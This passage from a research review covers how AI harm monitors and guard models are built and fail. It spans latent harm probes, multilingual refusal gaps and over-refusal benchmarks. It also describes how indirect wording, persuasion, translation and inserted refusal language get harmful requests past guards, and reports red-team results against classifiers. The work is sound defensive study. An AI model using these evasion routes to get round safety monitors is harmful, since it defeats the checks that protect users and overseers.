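Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they pushed a harmless request along the harm direction, the model's answer to whether the request could cause harm changed from no to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals but generally didn't change that answer. With the model Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

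Failures in other languages are consistent with this. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harm direction learned from the first group still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second. However, scores along this direction were lower in the second group, so fewer harmful requests reached the range where the models usually refuse. Adding more of the harm direction to the activations restored many refusals.

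*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in another multilingual model. Harm was most visible in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal grew in the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Such a model could detect harm equally well across languages and still refuse more often in some languages than in others.

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found a more direct failure in a model modified to save computing power by skipping some of its layers. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model's activations were already on the harmful side at layer 20, but it still gave a harmful answer. In a few cases, running or skipping a single later layer changed a refusal into a harmful answer or the reverse. Another 170 refusals stayed the same after such a change. The finding shows that a model can recognize a request as harmful and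 still answer it, but a model that skips layers isn't a good guide to how often this happens in an ordinary one.

The language results also suggest using a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to set a better threshold for it. An operator can easily detect that a message is in Swahili and apply the threshold for Swahili. A separate threshold for indirect wording would be harder to apply, because indirect wording has no such clear boundary and is common in harmless questions too.

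### Recognising harm or predicting a refusal

A probe meant to detect harm may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with 15 open models, comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. The probe's scores should be similar in both models if it responds only to the prompt, but should differ with the models' decisions if it responds to what each model is about to do.

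For models A and B, let π_AB be the probability that A's probe gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused and B answered than to one that A answered and B refused. Let π_BA be the same probability with the models exchanged. The measure is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If both probes give every prompt the same score, whatever raises π_AB lowers π_BA by the same amount, so Π is 0. If each probe follows its own model's decisions perfectly, both probabilities are 1 and so is Π. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. A direct estimate of how likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal scored 0.45. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the end of the request encodes a judgement largely independent of the refusal.

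But misleading wording easily disturbed that independent judgement. Mishra and colleagues collected 1,712 harmful requests with such wording, including slang, persuasive arguments and disguises used in earlier attacks, and 536 harmless requests that looked suspicious. A typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. When Latent Guard read the end of the request and could flag only as many harmless requests as the model refused, it caught 23% of the harmful ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, which did not use the model's activations, caught 24%.

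The same method caught 44% of the harmful requests when it read the activations just before the reply. But by then its score closely followed the model's own decision, and part of its apparent advantage came from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched the replies for standard refusal phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. An outside audit examined 135 replies that this search had counted as answers to harmful requests and found that only 13 gave harmful help, so the method was often detecting reluctance that the search had missed.

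Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard's method one layer at a time and found no layer where it was both independent of the model's decision and better at catching harm than the model's refusals. Karne found something similar in Gemma. A monitor that depends on the model's tendency to refuse will be weak on requests the model readily answers, and the more independent reading is weak when the wording hides the harm.

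The two studies rank the monitors differently. Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful requests in the test by Mishra and colleagues, far more than Latent Guard did at the end of the request, but it was the worst of the seven monitors on Karne's indirect requests. The two tests used different kinds of rewording and different harmless prompts. A monitor's rank on one kind of disguised request is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

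More training data helped when requests came with persuasive arguments. A probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples ranked these requests as well as it ranked requests without the arguments, while text classifiers trained on the same examples ranked them less well. The activations therefore contained some information about harm that the text classifiers did not pick up. But across all the misleading requests, the probe caught no more of the harmful ones than the model's own refusals did.

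### Where else the signal might be

Some probes may fail because they read only the final token. *Before the Last Token* reports that signs of harm often appear earlier in a prompt and are no longer visible at the final token. But reading more tokens was not enough to catch the indirect requests in Karne's test. The attention probe could use every token and still missed 259 of the 344 requests, only 11 fewer than the linear probe.

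A model may also represent an act as wrong without that representation affecting whether it refuses. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, copied parts of a model's moral representations from one request to another and measured how its behaviour changed. In the open model OLMo-3, copying more of these representations changed its moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the copy included a single direction associated with harm. This could explain how a model can judge an act to be wrong and still help someone carry it out. But this causal test used only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a related check suggested that refusals in Llama-3.1 draw on broader moral content.

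Karne didn't ask Gemma whether the indirect requests could cause harm. If Gemma had identified potential harm in requests it answered, that would suggest it could recognise the harm but didn't use that ability when replying. The harm reading alone can't show whether this was the case, because it measures one direction at one point in the prompt.

The harm signal may also return once the model starts to answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, including some that had suppressed the signal before the reply began. As the models wrote their harmful answers, the signal rose again, strongly for two of the three kinds of attack and moderately for the third. By then the models were already answering, and they rarely switched to refusing. These were deliberate attacks rather than softer wording, so the result may not apply to Karne's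 requests. If it does, a monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it could stop some harmful replies that a check on the request would miss.

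## Training filters to look past wording

Karne's experiments suggested that Qwen3Guard misses indirect requests partly because it treats blunt wording as evidence of harm. Guard models learn such associations from labelled examples, so better examples might remove them. Karne tested this by retraining Qwen3Guard on several sets of examples.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A filter that flags everything would catch every indirect request, so a fair test also needs harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Two public benchmarks include such requests.

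*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that use alarming words. One example is "What's the best way to gut a fish?" It also contains 200 harmful questions with similar wording, so a model can't pass by answering everything. In the paper's tests, Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright. The paper attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to certain words regardless of the rest of the sentence.

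A year later, newer models could answer almost all of XSTest, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a larger and harder test of over-refusal. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn each one into five harmless requests on related subjects. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless, and 80,000 passed. About 1,000 that at least three leading models refused form a harder subset.

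Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by how many harmful requests they refused, and again by how many harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, so most models that were better at refusing harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. But newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors, which suggests that developers can improve the trade-off.

### Retraining Qwen3Guard

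Karne used 450 of the 647 requests for training and kept 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests when worded indirectly, and the main measure was how many of these the guard flagged. Karne reset the threshold after each retraining so that the guard flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The figures are averages over three training runs.

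The last column of the table gives the average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other benchmarks. These include requests with persuasive arguments, translations, slang and ciphers.

| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest questions flagged | Recall on unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
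| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Karne first trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 ordinary harmless prompts from WildChat. This raised recall on the indirect requests from 24% to 42%, but it also raised the number of XSTest questions the guard flagged from one to about 34 out of 250. Karne attributes the extra flags to alarming words appearing only in the harmful examples, so that the guard learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm.

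Training the guard on the indirect, direct and blunt versions of each harmful request raised its recall to 98%, but it then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. The harmless training examples were still ordinary prompts, so indirect wording appeared mostly in the harmful ones.

An operator could easily overlook these false alarms, because the guard flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts in their original wording. Its threshold allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary prompts overall. If it flagged 16.1% of the indirect ones, indirect prompts could make up at most about 6% of ordinary traffic (1 divided by 16.1). The false alarms would therefore fall mainly on a small group of users who write indirectly.

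Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless requests, each in the same three wordings. The guard now flagged only 1.1% of indirect harmless requests and still caught 89% of the harmful ones. Its recall on the 24 unseen tests fell from 64% to 55%. Those tests contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flags all indirect wording will do well on them. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from flagging indirect wording itself, which Karne was trying to prevent.

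Even this version flagged 9.4% of the XSTest questions. The harmless examples now included indirect wording, but still few alarming words.

### How OR-Bench undid the gains

To reduce these false alarms, Karne took 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from OR-Bench and added them to the training set that had three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. The share of XSTest questions flagged fell by only about one percentage point, while recall on the unseen tests dropped from 55% to 44%, the same as for the untouched guard. Recall on requests with persuasive arguments fell from 36% to 4%.

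Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench requests are indirect, touch on harmful subjects, and are all labeled "safe". Requests that use persuasion to get past a filter are written in a similar style, so the guard learned to let them through. XSTest questions are usually blunt, which may explain why the new examples helped so little there.

The example counts support this. Karne repeated the harmful requests to match the number of harmless ones, so the training set contained 900 indirect harmful examples. It also had 450 indirect harmless examples and the 1,350 harmless ones from OR-Bench. If all the OR-Bench examples count as indirect, two thirds of the indirect examples were labelled safe.

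The effect was much worse when Karne added OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording. Few of those requests were indirect, so almost every indirect example in the training data was labelled safe. The guard then caught only 4% of the indirect harmful requests, down from 42%, and none of those with persuasive arguments.

Some OR-Bench requests may also be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues estimated that if one in ten of their prompts had been harmful before the vote, 1.8% could still be harmful after it. At that rate, about 24 of Karne's 1,350 examples would be mislabeled, probably too few to explain such a large drop.

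### What the last variant recovered

Karne's final version added 450 harmless requests with alarming words, each in indirect, direct and blunt wording, to the ordinary harmless requests in three wordings. This reduced the share of XSTest questions flagged from 9.4% to 6.8%. Using 1,500 such requests instead of 450 made almost no difference.

Karne then added a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless requests. For each harmless training example, the quantity that training tries to minimise became

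−log p + w × Σ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ),

where p is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label. The sum runs over the guard's three possible verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. The untouched guard gives verdict k a probability of tₖ, and the guard in training gives it sₖ. The sum is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they diverge, and w sets the weight of the penalty.

With the penalty, the guard flagged 4.8% of the XSTest questions, or about 12 of the 250. That is close to the 4.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard, which Karne had not retrained, but far more than the one question that the unmodified Qwen3Guard flagged. The final version caught more of the requests written to deceive a filter than the version without the alarming-word examples and penalty (74% compared with 69%), but fewer of the requests with persuasive arguments (23% compared with 36%).

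Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger side effects. Before the extra training, it caught 5% of the indirect harmful requests. Training on three wordings of the harmful requests raised this to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of the indirect harmless requests. Adding harmless requests in three wordings to the training cut these false alarms to 1.3%, and the guard still caught 91% of the harmful requests. This version flagged 30% of the XSTest questions, and the final variant flagged 13%.

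### How far the improvement carries

The guard's recall on the indirect requests probably overstates how well it would do on real ones. Claude wrote nearly all the indirect requests in both the training and test sets, following the same instructions. The guard may therefore have learned to recognise how Claude phrases indirect requests, and people may phrase theirs differently.

The gains were smaller on the unseen tests, which are a better guide. Karne's final version had a recall of 52% on them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The guard without retraining reached 53% when Karne allowed it a false-positive rate of 2%, and it flagged only 1.6% of the XSTest questions at that setting. On requests unlike those in the training set, retraining therefore raised recall about as much as doubling the false-positive rate did.

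On requests like those in the training set, lowering the original guard's threshold worked less well than retraining it. Even at a false-positive rate of 10%, the original guard caught only 68% of the indirect test requests. An operator who trains a guard on examples from its own service could therefore gain much more than the unseen tests suggest. Karne recommends rewriting both harmful and harmless requests from that service to cover the range of ways its users phrase them.

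### Shortcuts in other guards

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *shortcut learning*. A model learns a pattern that predicts the right label in its training data but isn't the reason for the label. If every indirect example is harmful, a guard can do well in training by flagging indirect wording. Making half of those examples harmless leaves that rule no better than chance, so the guard has to use something else. Karne concludes that any style of wording that appears under only one label will become a shortcut.

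A filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in a given style learns to ignore that style. This isn't always ideal, because an openly stated aim is evidence of intent. But how much weight the filter should give a style depends on how often harmful and harmless users write that way, which most developers don't know.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a similar shortcut in guards that check a model's answers. They examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set with 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled harmless. Those labels were usually correct, but an answer can include a refusal and still give harmful help. Guards trained on this data tended to label an answer safe if it contained refusal language.

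To measure the effect, Feng and colleagues added refusal language to harmful answers without changing anything else. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three such additions changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Neutral sentences did so for only 0.7%. For two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, the refusal language changed the verdict on about 5% of the answers, and neutral sentences had almost as much effect. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 additional safe answers in more varied styles, including explanations of the risks and offers of other help. The smaller effect of refusal language on these two guards fits Karne's lesson, although they also differed from WildGuard in other ways.

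Feng and colleagues also repaired the guards without fully retraining them. They identified and suppressed a few components inside each guard that contributed to the shortcut. Across seven guards, this reduced the average share of harmful answers that refusal language could disguise from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards remained about as accurate on unaltered answers and could still recognise real refusals.

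### Guards that read a written policy

Some guards receive the operator's rules along with each request, so the operator can change what is forbidden without retraining the guard. In principle, these rules give the guard a better basis for judging a request than the request's style. gpt-oss-safeguard, the monitor least sensitive to wording in Karne's main test, works this way. With a different written policy, it missed 172 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, up from 153.

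But a guard may base its verdict on something other than the rules. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting the rule that a harmful exchange broke and keeping the others, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard, a model trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. A general-purpose model half its size did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which doesn't change what the policy allows, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

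Li and colleagues trained a guard with a different list of rules for every example, so it couldn't rely on a rule's position or on familiar phrases. The guard assesses the user's intent and then the relevant rules, using a compressed internal form instead of writing out its reasoning. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as a model of similar size that reasons in text. But accuracy can vary a lot between sets of policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 89.3% on one benchmark with user-defined policies and 71.8% on another for the same guard.

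The wording of the policy can matter too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the same test. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed 32% to 71%, nearly always in the expected direction. The smallest effect of a real policy change was more than three times as large as the largest effect of rewording, although Weng and colleagues say the models reacted to both with "comparable strength". A more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reversed no more verdicts when only the wording changed than when the test was repeated.

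### Training for consistent verdicts

A developer can also train a guard directly to give the same verdict on different wordings. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with six guards that check answers. They had a language model paraphrase each answer, then scored all the versions with the guard and chose a common target score. Training minimised

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the guard's safety score for version i, p̂ is the target, and n is the number of versions. No person has to label the answers, which makes the method cheap.

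When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards became more consistent partly by rating nearly everything safer, and their accuracy fell. A more cautious target, set near the less safe majority when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, worked better. It reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58% and raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by an average of about 2.5%.

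The results were mixed for styles that weren't in the guards' training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. The share of answers with at least one paraphrase that reversed Llama Guard 3's verdict fell from 58% to 37% among those it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those it had confidently rated safe. IBM's Granite Guardian showed the same pattern. The method also can't correct a guard that misjudges every version of an answer, because its training target comes from the guard's own scores. Karne's method avoids this by giving every version the correct label.

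Wording seems to matter less when a guard has other evidence to judge. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's instructions in six English styles without changing the action. For the general-purpose models, rewording changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than trivial changes in spacing did. Translation had a larger effect, and one specialised guard changed 12% of its verdicts when the instructions were in Swahili.

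These guards had an easier task than Karne's because they could examine the action the agent was about to take, which isn't available to a guard that checks only the incoming request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave exactly the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's instructions.

### Stating the intent before judging

Ferrao and colleagues tried to make classifiers work out the user's purpose before deciding whether a request is harmful. They trained the classifiers on their 1,275 annotated prompts. Six university students wrote the descriptions of intent and the harm labels, usually taking about a minute per prompt. The students' labels disagreed with the original dataset's on 27.5% of the prompts.

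The researchers tested several ways of using these descriptions. In the simplest, a model learned to write a one-sentence intent followed by its verdict. The most successful used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The model had to reason about the request, state the intent and then give a verdict. Its reward was

R = format × label × length × intent,

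where each factor measures one aspect of the answer. Because the factors are multiplied, a wrong verdict reduced the whole reward to zero. The intent factor came from a second language model, which compared the stated intent with the one that a person had written.

Ferrao and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged requests that are really harmful):

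F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model trained with the full reward, which had only 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.836 out of 1 across five benchmarks. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.815, and the best dedicated guard, Nemotron Safety 4B, averaged 0.809. The new model scored highest on two of the five benchmarks, XSTest and ToxicChat (a collection of real user conversations).

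Much of the improvement may have come from reasoning and better labels instead of accurate statements of intent. A model that had to state an intent, but received no reward for getting it right, scored 0.818, only 0.018 below the model that was rewarded for accuracy. In another experiment, Ferrao and colleagues trained a model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. Replacing the dataset's original labels with the students' labels raised its score by 0.011, from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it another 0.011, to 0.822.

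A classifier can also describe a request's intent correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. In some cases, the simplest version accurately described a harmless purpose but flagged the request anyway, apparently because it contained an alarming word. The version trained with reinforcement learning wrote almost the same description and let the request through. Training apparently strengthened the link between the stated purpose and the verdict.

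These scores can't be compared directly with Karne's, because F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests in a benchmark, and the researchers did not hold false positives at 1%. The benchmarks also don't test indirect wording separately. Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models*, found that defences that analyse intent could also fail at high rates.

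Ferrao and colleagues found that about 30% of the simplest classifier's errors remained after all the more advanced training methods they examined. Many of these errors involved deceptive framing or harmless requests with alarming words, and more varied training examples might reduce them. Others involved dual-use requests. If such a request contains no evidence of the user's purpose, a classifier that reads only the request can't reliably identify that purpose, no matter how good its training is.

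## Safe completions: limiting the detail of the answer

When a request gives no sign of the user's purpose, a developer can still limit how much detail the answer reveals. Someone who asks how car thieves work might own a car or want to steal one. A broad overview of well-known methods helps the owner and gives the thief little new information, while precise instructions would mostly help the thief. OpenAI uses the term *safe completion* for an answer that helps as much as it can while leaving out detail that would enable harm. The company trained GPT-5 to respond this way in 2025.

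### The case against refusing or complying

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

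Yuan and colleagues argue that limiting a model to either refusing or answering in full works especially badly in biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer may be dangerous even when a general one is harmless. A developer with only those two options must either refuse whole subjects, such as virology, or accept that some people will misuse the full answers.

OpenAI therefore also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old policy told the model to refuse requests that sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to it. The new one tells it to avoid "meaningful facilitation", meaning answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can do this, but general summaries usually don't.

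A user who states a plan to hurt people should still get a refusal, even if they ask only for general information that the policy would otherwise allow. A user who hides the same plan will therefore get more help than one who admits it, but that help should be limited to general information.

### How the reward works

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request with the relevant policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A second model discards answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. The examples include full answers to harmless requests, general guidance on restricted subjects, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

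The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which each answer earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the policy has an s of 0, a borderline one has a value in between, and an answer that fully complies has an s of 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

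Suppose a model could answer a dual-use request in four ways, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The general overview gets a much higher reward than the refusal, so training encourages the model to help where it safely can. But the overview with borderline detail gets the highest reward. Multiplying the two scores rules out severe violations, but it can reward a mild one that makes the answer much more useful. How often this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls as the answer becomes more detailed.

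### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training, so that comparison is the better test of the training's effect. The second pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but was also newer and more capable.

Both pairs answered about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model sorted the requests by intent and graded the answers. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the averages include only safe answers.

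| User's intent | Effect in the controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Unclear | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, more helpful by over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, more helpful |

The controlled comparison supports OpenAI's main argument, because safety improved where the user's intent was unclear. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively. A bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale, safety advice scores 2, and a useful alternative can score 3.

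Unsafe answers from the safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. In a separate test on 620 requests related to biological risks, the reasoning model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on these requests unchanged but raised helpfulness by about half a point.

The automated grader applied OpenAI's policy, which allows general information, so it could rate a general answer as safe even if the answer was useful to a criminal. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by having people compare answers to 2,000 requests without seeing the policy. These reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of answers safe with safe-completion training and 87% with refusal training. In each pair, they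 found the safe-completion model more helpful in over half of the comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in less than a third. The reviewers had a good record on office-type work, but they may not have known which details would matter to an attacker.

### How often general answers are unsafe

Safe completions work only if general answers are less dangerous than detailed ones. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 115 tasks, each written as a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request. The three versions asked for the same kind of help in similar detail, so that only the apparent intent differed. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four computer science students checked them.

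The researchers gave the requests to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and open models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers used each score to label the answer safe or unsafe.

They divided the answers to dual-use requests into four response modes:

- *Refusal*: the model declines to help.
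- *High-level answer*: the model stays on the requested topic but gives only general information.
- *Reframed answer*: the model turns the request into a safer task and gives concrete help with that.
- *Direct answer*: the model does what the user asked.

The first two columns of figures below are averages across the models. Multiplying them gives the last column, which is therefore approximate.

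| Response mode | Share of answers | Unsafe within the mode | Unsafe answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | about 2% | too few to rate | – |
| High-level answer | 22.0% | 58.1% | 13% |
| Reframed answer | 54.2% | 18.7% | 10% |
| Direct answer | 21.6% | 52.1% | 11% |

About a third of all answers were unsafe, and high-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that abstraction is not a reliable safety strategy, because an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. The results by type of task fit this explanation. Models were most consistently safe on requests for plans and procedures, where the danger is easy to see, and did worse on requests for explanations and troubleshooting.

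The data support the narrow conclusion that a developer can't assume an answer is safe because it is general, since more than half of the high-level answers were graded unsafe. When the four students scored 120 of Llama 3.3's answers, their harm scores for dual-use requests were 0.71 higher than Claude's on average. For benign and malicious requests, the difference was only 0.08. This strengthens the result because it suggests that Claude may have missed some harm in the dual-use answers, although the students weren't experts in most of the subjects.

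The comparison between modes is weaker evidence, because the models chose how to respond. They may have given general answers to the riskiest requests and direct answers to those that seemed harmless. General answers could then look as dangerous as direct ones even if leaving out detail made them safer. A fairer test would have the same model answer the same request in every mode.

Labeling answers only as safe or unsafe also hides differences in severity. A vague hint and a full set of instructions both count as one unsafe answer, so the high-level answers could have been unsafe just as often but much less harmful. OpenAI's results suggest that severity can change substantially even when the number of unsafe answers doesn't.

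The low rate of unsafe answers among reframed ones needs similar caution. Uppaal and colleagues recommend reframing as the better strategy, but this mode includes only answers to a task that is safer than the original, so we would expect them to be safer. The more useful finding is that nearly one in five was still unsafe. Because reframing was so common, unsafe reframed answers made up almost 30% of all unsafe answers.

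### The same request in five wordings

Uppaal and colleagues also worded each dual-use request in five ways, keeping its meaning and ambiguity. On average, all five answers were safe for 53.2% of the requests and all five were unsafe for 21.4%. For the remaining 25.4%, some wordings got safe answers and others got unsafe ones.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the wording. Fifteen of the 20 models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, so the same request can get different answers. About three quarters of the requests got the same verdict all five times. If a third of the answers had been unsafe at random, all five would have been safe for only about one request in eight. What the user wanted therefore mattered more than the wording, although a user who can try several wordings would still often find one that works.

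To find out why models gave unsafe answers, the researchers gave them the same requests again and had them choose between an unrestricted answer, a limited answer and a refusal. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had apparently failed to detect the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had just answered the same request unsafely. The question may have led them to choose safer options by suggesting that a limit might be needed. Even so, if a model can detect the risk when prompted, developers could use it to check answers before users see them.

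### Classifiers that check the answer

Anthropic's exchange classifier does such a check by reading the answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues trained and tested it only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results don't show how well it works on fraud, harassment or hacking.

Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unguarded model. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. This test is stricter than counting refusals, because an attack that draws only vague answers doesn't count.

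| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but testers found only one, which is too few to establish a difference between the systems. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four in the same number of attempts, and at the exchange classifier's rate, about two. The final system's clearest advantage is that it used about one fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power and performed at least as well.

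No tester found a single method that got harmful answers to all eight questions from the final system. Experts working outside the paid testing programme found such methods for the two-classifier version, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. All these people were trying to break the system, so the results don't show how often it would catch an ordinary request that merely leaves out a harmful purpose.

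The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is also an average across everyone who used the model. Most users never ask about anything close to a biological weapon, so the rate for biologists is probably much higher. Cunningham and colleagues found that one component, the activation probe, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

### How much useful detail survives

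An indirect request is dangerous only if its answer is still useful. When testers disguised questions heavily, the answers got much worse. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with another.

Ordinary indirect wording seems to reduce the usefulness of answers much less. In Karne's human check, nearly all of Gemma's answers to softened requests still served the original aim. Uppaal and colleagues found something similar when the purpose was unclear. When the model safely answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, its dual-use answers were only 0.04 less helpful on a scale from 0 to 1. This is encouraging for honest users, because a safe answer to an ambiguous question can still be helpful.

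Other models sometimes give partial answers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models requests to design proteins, including some that involved toxins or dangerous microbes. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the riskier requests and partly answered another 64%. A test that counted only refusals would treat those partial answers as full compliance. But counting partial answers doesn't show whether the model left out the details that could enable harm.

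Harmful detail is much rarer in answers to everyday questions. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that real users had asked chatbots about subjects such as health, money, law and personal safety. They found that 4.6% of the answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite contained detail that could directly enable harm. The rate was 4.0% for factual questions and 5.2% for open-ended ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

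That figure can't be compared directly with the one third of dual-use answers that Uppaal and colleagues found unsafe. Their requests were deliberately ambiguous, while most WILDSEEK questions were innocent. Ceron and colleagues also counted an answer as unsafe only if it contained something a person could act on, such as working attack code or step-by-step instructions for a crime. They would have counted a general explanation of a weakness as safe, but that is the kind of answer Uppaal and colleagues worry about.

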